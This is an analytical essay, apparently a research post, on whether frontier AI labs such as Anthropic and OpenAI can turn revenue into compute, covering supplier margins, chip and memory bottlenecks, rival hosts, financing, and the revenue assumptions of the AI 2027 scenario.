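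The 89 percent figure is misleading as a measure of the whole market because it covers only startups, leaving out Google, Microsoft and the established software companies that sell AI features. It also counts revenue before the labs pay their cloud hosts. The same two labs were spending over $30 billion a year more than they earned.

Nvidia's operating profit in the quarter to October 2025 was $36 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue a year later was less than that, and the two labs together made an operating loss of about $11.5 billion. Although many of Nvidia's customers have nothing to do with these labs, there is little doubt that chip suppliers have earned most of the profit so far.

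However, profit is a poor measure of how much a lab can reinvest. A lab that spends every spare dollar on research compute reports no profit, yet it is reinvesting as fast as it can. The 40 cents per dollar that Anthropic spent on research and training compute in the first half of 2026 count as a cost in its accounts. Even after paying for compute, its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash during the first nine months of the year, despite an operating loss of $1.3 billion. So if labs continue to collect most of the revenue from AI software, a leader with growing sales can buy more research compute without reporting a large profit.

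High supplier margins reduce the amount of compute that a dollar buys. They do not change how much compute one lab can buy relative to another that pays the same prices, but a company that owns its data centers and designs its chips gains an advantage over both. In the estimate above, the lab pays 35 cents in rent, and about 18 cents of that is profit for the host and the chip designer. Google could therefore get the same compute for roughly half the price, although it has to put up the capital and pay the chip company Broadcom to help make its chips. A lab that rents might need almost twice Google's AI budget to get the same compute.

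### How payments to a host can fund a rival

All of Anthropic's main hosts now compete with it or finance a competitor. Like Google, Microsoft is building its own frontier models, as Sweezy (2026) reports. Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. SpaceX owns xAI, and Zinner reports that Anthropic could be paying SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available. That is $37 billion a year, or nearly half of Anthropic's October run rate. However, either company can cancel the agreement from early 2027 with 90 days' notice.

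Suppose a host keeps a quarter of the leader's rent as profit and spends all of that profit on compute for its own lab. For every $100 in rent, the leader gets compute that costs the host $75 to provide, and the host's lab gets $25 worth. However fast the leader's revenue grows, renting from this host cannot give it more than three times as much compute as the host's lab gains. If the leader splits its spending equally among three such hosts, it can gain nine times as much compute as each host's lab, but the three labs together still gain a third as much as the leader.

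Real hosts spend some of their profit on other things, which weakens the effect, but they also strengthen it by charging marketplace fees. Corden (2026) cites an estimate that Microsoft, one such host, gets around 70 percent of its AI revenue from OpenAI.

Suppliers also send money back to the lab. In the spring of 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions, according to Zinner. Amazon bought $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion. Broadcom is lending Anthropic money to rent chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The $42 billion of notes carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

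In return for this financing, the suppliers get a claim on the lab's future earnings as well as its current spending. They also have a reason to keep the lab financially healthy. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its advertising business. A supplier with that much at stake could lose more from a fall in the lab's value than it would gain by charging the lab more for computing power.

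## Can revenue buy compute when chips are scarce?

A lab that has money left after paying its suppliers still needs someone to sell it more chips. How many it can get within a year depends mostly on factories, data centers and power connections that other companies have already started building.

### Why supply responds slowly

A shortage at any step in making and installing AI chips holds back the whole supply of compute. The chips are made on silicon wafers, which a manufacturer such as TSMC takes three to four months to process. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data much faster than ordinary memory can. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a stack takes more than six months to make. The finished chips go into servers, which need a data center with enough electricity and cooling.

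Companies can get a little more out of existing plants, but a large increase takes new ones. The times below are rough.

| Step | Time to add a lot of capacity |
|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | 2 to 3 years |
| Advanced packaging | about 1 year in an existing building |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 2 years for a new factory |
| Data center | usually 1 to 2 years |
| Power | 1 to 5 years or more |

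TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in January that this would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, because a new factory takes two to three years to build. Packaging can expand faster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025 that packaging capacity had roughly quadrupled in less than two years but was still a bottleneck.

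By October 2025, SK Hynix had sold all the memory it would make in 2026. Memory makers can convert production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, but high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area for the same amount of storage. Each converted line therefore removes about three gigabytes of ordinary memory from the market for every gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory it adds.

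Data centers can go up quickly in unusual cases. In 2024, xAI got the first 100,000 chips running at its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and mobile gas generators. A large new connection to the American grid can take several years. Many builders have turned to their own gas turbines instead, leaving the manufacturer GE Vernova with a backlog of orders stretching into 2029 by the end of 2025. The United States will also have to double its transmission capacity by 2050, according to government estimates cited by OpenAI (2025). Local opposition to data centers is growing too. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that capacity under contract is not the same as capacity that has power and permits and is running.

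These bottlenecks remained in late 2026. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, still described demand as exceeding supply.

### How long can one buyer outgrow the supply?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

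In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while its raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. A lab can therefore serve more customers without a matching increase in compute, which leaves more chips for research, but its rivals get the same benefit from the same hardware.

Suppose a lab buys 15 percent of the world's yearly supply of compute. Its purchases grow fourfold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, so its share multiplies by 1.6 each year. It needs the entire supply after

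t = ln(1/0.15) / ln(4/2.5) ≈ 4.0 years

The table sets the first year's world supply at 100.

| Years later | World supply | Lab's purchases | Lab's share | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 85 |
| 1 | 250 | 60 | 24% | 190 |
| 2 | 625 | 240 | 38% | 385 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 960 | 61% | 603 |
| 4 | 3,906 | 3,840 | 98% | 66 |

For three years, the other buyers can also buy more each year, so they may not resist the lab's growth much. In the fourth year, they would have to cut their purchases by almost 90 percent. They would surely resist that, and the lab would probably have to slow down before then.

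A lab reaches the limit sooner if another lab grows as fast. Two labs that each start with 15 percent of the supply would together need all of it after 2.6 years. If supply only doubled each year, a single lab would need all of it after 2.7 years.

These growth rates are realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Once the leading labs have absorbed the compute that others now use, continued fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, even as chips get cheaper for the same performance. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. The big cloud companies are also running out of their own money to invest. According to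 Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

### What extra money buys in a shortage

Chip sellers reserve much of their output for customers who sign long contracts, rather than selling it all to the highest bidder. These customers often promise to pay even if they do not use the capacity, and a supplier can borrow against that promise to build more. Some customers also pay part of the price in advance. Nvidia's similar promises to its own suppliers came to about $50 billion by October 2025. Nvidia may therefore have already reserved the wafers, memory and packaging that a newcomer with cash needs.

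Suppliers also favor some customers. From 2023 to 2025, the five largest cloud companies accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips, and Epoch AI assumes they paid less per chip than the average customer. If Nvidia sold each chip to the highest bidder, large buyers would get no discount during a shortage. Nvidia presumably values big, dependable orders enough to give up some immediate profit.

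Chips outside these contracts can become extremely expensive. Suppose chipmakers deliver a million chips this quarter, 900,000 of them already promised at $30,000 each. A lab spends $1 billion on the remaining 100,000 and other buyers spend $2 billion, so these also sell for $30,000 each and the lab gets a third of them. Now suppose the lab has a very good quarter and spends $4 billion instead.

| | Price per chip | Lab's chips | Cost of each extra chip |
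|---|---|---|---|
| Lab spends $1 billion, others $2 billion | $30,000 | 33,000 | |
| Lab spends $4 billion, others $2 billion | $60,000 | 67,000 | $90,000 |
| Lab spends $4 billion, others $4 billion | $80,000 | 50,000 | $180,000 |

The lab pays three times the contract price for each extra chip if the others don't respond, and six times if they double their spending. In both cases, the total number of chips that quarter stays the same. Higher prices encourage suppliers to build more, but the extra supply takes at least a year to arrive.

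Chip rental prices jumped in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Companies with older fixed-price contracts escaped the increase.

### Anthropic's short-term compute

Anthropic's accounts show how expensive it can be for a lab to grow faster than it planned. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47 percent. About half of the third-quarter spending, $5.0 billion, went to expensive short-term compute.

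Anthropic does not say how much more it paid for this short-term compute than for multi-year supply, but the difference can be roughly estimated. At the second quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending, the third quarter's revenue would have needed only $8.2 billion of compute, $1.7 billion less than Anthropic spent. If higher prices caused all of the extra spending, the short-term compute cost about 50 percent more than multi-year supply. The premium could be smaller, because Anthropic may have used some of the new chips for research that had not yet produced revenue. It could also be larger, because Anthropic says that efficiency improvements hid part of the effect.

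The shortage resulted partly from caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company must order compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will generate. It could lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its expectations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A company that plans this way will usually be short of compute, and very short in a year when revenue grows twelvefold.

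Anthropic has since ordered computing power years ahead. It put its commitments at $895.4 billion on November 2 and at $900.9 billion eight days later, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half is due by the end of 2030, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The table combines figures from FutureSearch, Rijo and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Does it have its own AI models? |
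|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | about $161 billion | No |
| Google | about $121 billion | Yes |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Yes |
| Microsoft | at least $45 billion | Yes |

The four suppliers with their own models account for about 44 percent of the total.

These contracts do not guarantee delivery. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding money or premises, or can be cancelled. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, so the risk is mostly in later capacity. For example, according to Cape Fear Advisors, a $34.9 billion commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility.

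Anthropic's customers have promised it much less. At the end of June, their contracts committed them to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn. Anthropic has been moving large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, in exchange for lower prices. If this succeeds, Anthropic can order compute early with less risk.

### Is money ever the limit?

So far, lenders have been willing to finance much more compute than Anthropic could pay for from its revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that nearly $50 billion of debt was financing a building program that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

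The lenders release their money in about 16 stages, as the equipment arrives. They expected to pay out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Raising the rest of the money today would not get Anthropic these chips sooner. Epoch AI concludes that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth.

That was in August. In late October, Elon Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with many of those companies, so he has an interest in making them look weak. But Anthropic's amended prospectus also warns that it may receive capacity late, at a higher price or not at all if its suppliers cannot borrow. Money could therefore become a limit again, even for a lab with plenty of it, because its suppliers may not have enough.

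### Why do rivals sell?

SpaceX owns xAI, but in May 2026 it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. One reason may be that SpaceX could not make full use of it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that communication delays and mismatched chips caused trouble when SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Those problems matter less to a customer that runs the site separately.

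The price was also attractive to SpaceX. Under the terms it published in June, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. That is more than twice the rental price of an H100, although some of the chips are newer and more powerful. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium. In return, Anthropic got an unusually large block of capacity in one place, which IDC (2026) sees as a reason it chose SpaceX over smaller cloud companies.

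By the third quarter, a single customer was providing $5.0 billion of SpaceX's revenue, about a third of the total. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. The amount almost exactly matches Anthropic's short-term compute spending, though neither company has confirmed that the two figures refer to the same money.

Refusing to sell often does little harm to a competitor. Suppose a host could earn $3 an hour by using a chip for its own models, and the leading lab offers $5. If the lab could rent a similar chip elsewhere for $5.50, a refusal would cost the host $2 and the lab only 50 cents. So each host has a reason to sell, even if all of them would be better off if none did.

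If there are no other sellers, though, a refusal deprives the leader of the chip altogether. The host's own use of the chip may also become more valuable during takeoff. If AI agents can do most AI research, an hour of computing might be worth $20 to the host's own lab, and the host would no longer accept the leader's $5. The leader's revenue might then buy less compute from its rivals just when more compute would be most useful.

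### Who could refuse?

SpaceX could stop selling compute to Anthropic soonest. By October, the two companies had expanded their agreements to about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire monthly compute bill in the third quarter. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as the contracts allow, Anthropic would lose one part of this capacity by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

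Musk said that the short term of the original deal "was our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models if the agreements ended. But it would lose a third of its revenue unless it found another customer, so it has a strong reason to continue. Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrives.

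Google, Amazon and Microsoft have longer contracts with Anthropic, so they would find it harder to withdraw. They could still refuse to expand those contracts, or give new chips to their own projects first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic adds that they could learn about its business from its orders. Their stakes in Anthropic discourage them from holding back compute, and all three also use its models.

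Companies further up the supply chain, such as Nvidia and TSMC, have more power but less reason to use it, because they don't sell competing frontier models and they benefit from having several strong customers. A government could override them all, and the United States already uses export controls to restrict which foreign buyers can get advanced chips.

### Ways round the shortage

A lab can depend less on Nvidia by using custom chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That was twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter. But custom chips compete with Nvidia's for much of the same manufacturing, packaging and memory. Even Google has reportedly had to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips because it could not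 get enough TPUs. Anthropic can at least use whichever chips are available, because it spent years developing software that divides its work among different makers' chips.

Paying for a new chip factory would add to the world's supply, but a factory begun at the end of 2026 would produce almost nothing before 2029. The manufacturer would also want a guarantee that someone will buy the chips for years afterwards. If takeoff lasts only a year or two, the lab would have to give that guarantee before it knows when takeoff will start.

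Outbidding other cloud customers is much faster, because their chips are already running. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest served purposes such as recommending videos, generating images and running open-weight models. A lab whose AI workers earn far more per chip could take over much of this capacity as contracts expire. Some owners would be expensive to persuade, though. Meta's recommendation systems, for example, support a very profitable advertising business. Scattered chips are also better suited to serving customers than to training one large model.

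Anthropic is trying a cheaper form of early booking, called Anthropic Direct. The company secures buildings and power well in advance but waits to order chips until it knows better what it needs. Buildings and power often take longer to obtain than chips from an existing factory, so securing them early shortens the wait without committing Anthropic to the full cost. Partners find and run the sites, and Anthropic leases the chips. The first leases total $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

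According to Epoch AI, four main developers and their partners are preparing five data centers for Anthropic at different sites, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Sites with permits and a large power connection are scarce, so Anthropic can get capacity sooner by using sites that several companies already control.

Rivals that own their chips need none of these arrangements. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Much of it serves their cloud customers, including the leading labs, but the owners can decide what to do with it when those contracts end. A rival with a long lease at an old price has a similar advantage until the lease ends. When the leader bids up the price of compute, it also raises the value of the chips these rivals already control.

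## Has faster revenue growth produced a larger share of compute?

If revenue buys compute, the labs whose sales grew fastest between 2023 and 2026 should have gained on the others in compute. Anthropic's sales grew fastest, and it did gain on its rivals, but by much less than we would expect from its revenue.

### How much compute each lab uses

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five labs had for research, training and serving customers. OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates how many Nvidia chips that much power could run, given the chips on sale at the time, and gets 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. A separate estimate from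 OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity for those years. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity, but the figure is plausible, since a single Amazon campus in Indiana was running about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic.

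Google and Meta own more chips than either company rents. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how many of these chips go to their frontier labs and how many to cloud customers, advertising and recommendations. Epoch AI assumes that the labs get roughly half at each company, with a wide margin of error.

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates in millions of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers each range 90 percent likely to contain the true figure.

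| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth in compute | Growth in revenue run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5x | 3.8x |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8x | unknown |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7x | about 9x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.0x | unknown |
| xAI | 0.20 | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | 3.1x | unknown |

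Anthropic's share of the five labs' compute rose from 14 to 19 percent during 2025. OpenAI's rose from 26 to 28 percent, and xAI's fell from 14 to 10 percent. These changes are uncertain. If we estimate OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 from its spending instead of its power capacity, we get 0.51 million, and its compute growth in 2025 drops to about 3.4x.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million, or 38 to 51 percent of the working total, which fits Epoch AI's judgment that they probably used less than half. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute grew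 faster, so OpenAI's share grew by about half and Anthropic's nearly doubled.

However, xAI's compute tripled while its revenue run rate was below $1 billion. Google DeepMind's and Meta's compute roughly quadrupled, funded mostly by older businesses. A lab could therefore expand its compute very quickly in 2025 without much AI revenue, and only growth beyond these rates is likely to reflect higher sales.

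### What did OpenAI's early lead buy?

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's revenue run rate was more than five times Anthropic's, but OpenAI had only about 1.8 times as much compute, or 2.4 times using the estimate from spending. Investors made up most of the difference. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024, although its run rate was only about $1 billion by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic projected in December 2025 that it would have an operating loss of $5.2 billion for the year, before depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which means customers were paying for less than half of its costs.

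OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in compute was closer to its lead in fundraising than to its lead in revenue. By 2025 it had raised about 50 percent more money in total, and at the end of that year it had 46 percent more compute. Its revenue was about 130 percent higher. One pair of companies in one year can't prove much, but this is what we would expect if investors were paying for most of the growth in compute.

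OpenAI's lead in compute was still very useful. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI also used its compute to serve around a billion people. But Anthropic had enough compute to build a better coding agent, which businesses paid for by the token.

OpenAI continued to treat compute as its main advantage. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim argued that Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced investor demand for its shares by April, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. Both taekim and the investors were partly right. Anthropic ran short of compute and had to buy it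 at high prices, and OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn even though it probably still had more compute.

### Has Anthropic's revenue lead closed the gap?

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

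The table compares the companies' spending with their revenue run rates at the end of each year. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 is planned spending that its president, Greg Brockman, described in court testimony. Anthropic's 2026 spending figure is probably too low because it assumes that the company spends the same amount in the fourth quarter as in the third.

| Year | OpenAI's compute spending | Anthropic's compute spending | Anthropic's spending relative to OpenAI's | Anthropic's run rate relative to OpenAI's |
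|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion | 37% | 18% |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% | 43% |
| 2026 | $50 billion | $29 billion | 57% | 162% (October) |

Between 2024 and 2026, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's grew ninefold, while the same ratio for compute spending grew only about 1.5-fold. Accounting explains some of this gap, because Anthropic books cloud sales at full price. But even if we cut Anthropic's October run rate by 40 percent, it still matches OpenAI in revenue but not in compute spending.

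One reason is that Anthropic began by spending far more than it earned. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.50 on compute for each dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, it was spending 48 cents. Much of its revenue growth therefore replaced investors' money instead of adding to it.

The other reason is that compute growth lags revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue run rate passed OpenAI's around the end of March 2026. Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in May, and its compute spending rose 77 percent in the third quarter to $9.9 billion, still below the $12.5 billion a quarter that OpenAI's plan for the year averages. Anthropic also got less compute per dollar because about half its spending went to expensive short-term compute, although the Google and Amazon chips it rents under longer contracts may be cheaper than Nvidia's.

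When Anthropic will catch up with OpenAI in compute is uncertain. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that both companies would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If those forecasts are right, Anthropic will have caught up in compute about nine months after it did in revenue. Based on the spending figures, it could take longer. If Anthropic spends 57 percent as much as OpenAI in 2026, and its spending keeps growing fourfold a year while OpenAI's grows threefold, it will not match OpenAI's spending until 2028.

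The companies' plans don't show Anthropic overtaking OpenAI soon either. Parekh compares Anthropic's $895 billion of compute commitments with $750 billion for OpenAI, but Anthropic's payments run to 2045, and only about half are due by the end of 2030. OpenAI expected to spend its $750 billion by 2030, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛*, 龙's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. OpenAI was aiming for 30 gigawatts by then. Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in the 11 months to September, on top of the one or two it already had, and has signed for more since. Anthropic's figures are mostly contracts, whereas OpenAI's are targets that it may struggle to finance if its revenue stays flat.

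### Money from other sources

Google can fund a frontier lab from search and advertising. In 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion on a category of costs that is mostly shared AI research. That is almost 90 percent of the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google also gets more compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute costs less than $1 per H100-equivalent per hour, compared with a market price of about $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

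Meta's advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year. xAI can draw on SpaceX, and in mid-2026 it still had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents after renting out Colossus 1, nearly as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Even Google has had to rent chips from another company. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for the use of 110,000 chips, starting in October 2026. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, several times what Google DeepMind's own compute costs.

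Anthropic has no older business, but it can sell shares. It offered 980 million in November (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale was worth $81.3 billion, nearly five times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Some of the shares came from existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*), so about $79.4 billion went to the company. Oreskovic estimated that Anthropic could raise $118 billion in all, including $26 billion from business partners and the proceeds from extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

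At the third quarter's rate of spending, this $118 billion would pay for almost three years of compute. If spending keeps quadrupling every year, the money would last about one year.

Little of the money Anthropic raised before the share sale has gone to chips. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned. The unspent money is still useful, because suppliers and lenders are more willing to sign long contracts with a company that could pay them through a bad year.

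### Why cause is hard to establish

Investors pay for compute based on the revenue they expect. Epoch AI points out that lenders committed much of the nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's building program before its sales rose sharply in 2026. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years, and a company set up to buy them borrowed against those future lease payments to fund the purchase.

The interest rates give some idea of how far lenders trusted Anthropic's future sales. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of the chip debt, which Broadcom had agreed to back, and 8.5 percent on a smaller, unbacked part. The backed debt is also repaid first, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference. By November 2026, Broadcom was backing a $63 billion chip deal, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

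Suppose a lab releases a good model in January and its sales double by June. In February, investors see the model's early results and pay for chips that arrive the following year. A chart would show revenue rising before compute, but the model's quality caused both increases, and the chips would have arrived even if sales had disappointed. Compute also raises revenue, since a lab that is turning customers away can sell more as soon as it gets more chips, as was the case for Anthropic during much of 2026.

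Anthropic's short-term compute is the best evidence that revenue itself helps a company get more compute. The company had planned cautiously and did not foresee how fast its sales would grow in the spring, so it can't have ordered this compute on the basis of earlier forecasts. The surge in sales probably caused most of this spending, within about six months and at a high price. Investors' enthusiasm may also have helped, but Anthropic's operations were bringing in cash, so it could have paid for much of the extra compute from sales. The other half of the third quarter's compute bill came from commitments made before the surge could have been foreseen, or at least from contracts negotiated on longer horizons.

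### Serving customers or doing research

The known figures for how labs divide their compute between customers and research are rough.

| Lab and period | Serving customers | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | under half | over half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | under half | over half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 27% | 73% |

The figures for Anthropic are shares of spending, and the 2026 split depends on how the company divides the cost of chips that serve both purposes. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents of research compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had at least 600,000, so OpenAI's lead in research compute was smaller than its lead in revenue. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments, not for the final training of released models.

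Google's split is less clear. Its finance chief said about half of its AI compute goes to the cloud business, which includes selling Gemini to companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training takes another 40 percent. Epoch AI doubts both figures can be right, because together they would leave only a tenth for consumer chatbots, search, advertising and everything else.

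A lab can sell more AI labor without doing less research. Suppose it earns $10 an hour, after other costs, by using a chip to serve customers, and can rent a similar chip for $5 an hour. Each hour of sales then pays for two hours of research, so the lab should keep selling as long as customers want more and there are chips to rent. If the rent rises to $12, an hour of sales pays for only 50 minutes of research, and a lab that cares most about its next model should use its chip for research instead. If there are no chips to rent, the lab has to decide whether the $10 is worth more to it than an hour of research.

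Anthropic may already have had to choose between using compute to serve customers and using it for research. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, and it said that it lacked the compute to meet demand. Yet it used almost three-quarters of its compute budget for research. Perhaps it valued an hour of chip time for research at several times what that hour cost. But some research chips may be poorly suited to serving customers, and the $7 figure may leave out part of the cost of serving them.

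Research will become a more attractive use of compute if AI agents can do more of it. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,400 of AI labor per working day, they would use $600 million a year. After six more doublings, they would use $38 billion a year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's current revenue run rate. OpenAI would eventually run short of chips or useful experiments, but its researchers could be competing with its customers for compute well before then.

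A leading lab with plenty of cash could afford to sell less. If Anthropic had given up a fifth of its third-quarter sales, it would have lost $3.4 billion, or about 3 percent of what it raised in November. It would lose more later, as customers moved to rivals and investors lowered their expectations, and it would still owe its suppliers the minimum payments in its contracts. A lab in this position would probably start by raising prices or tightening usage limits on its best model, and keep selling smaller models that need less compute. Its share of revenue could then fall while its lead in research grew.

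## What revenue did takeoff scenarios assume, and what happened?

In April 2025, almost six years after his post on soft takeoff, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI develops from unreliable assistants into superintelligence by the end of 2027. At the time, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for such AI, but thought it would probably take longer. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors start three to nine months behind.

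### OpenBrain's revenue and compute

One of the co-authors, Romeo Dean, worked out what OpenBrain would earn and spend. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 revenue forward.

| Year | Revenue | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 2024 | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion |
| 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion |
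| 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion |

Dean says revenue and costs both grow about threefold a year, but the compute bill in the table grows only 2.5-fold in each of the last two years.

The story itself gives OpenBrain's 2026 revenue as $35 billion, not $45 billion. The lower figure fits the rest of the forecast better. The forecast puts the run rate at about $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $50 billion a year later. If sales grew at a steady rate between those points, revenue for the year would be about $31 billion. With $35 billion of revenue and $40 billion of compute costs, OpenBrain would still need investors' money in 2026.

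OpenBrain's compute grows 40-fold between December 2024 and December 2027, because the world's stock of AI compute grows about tenfold and the company's share rises from about 5 percent to 20 percent. Dean modelled a single leader because he expected a lead to compound as the company spent revenue on more compute and used AI to automate its research. He called this highly uncertain and wrote that the projections could describe any of the top three companies.

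Even so, OpenBrain does not have much more compute than its closest rival. Dean used OpenAI as the example of a leader with 20 percent of the world's compute, which is 1.25 times the 16 percent he gave Google's frontier AI work. He gave xAI 12 percent and Anthropic 11 percent.

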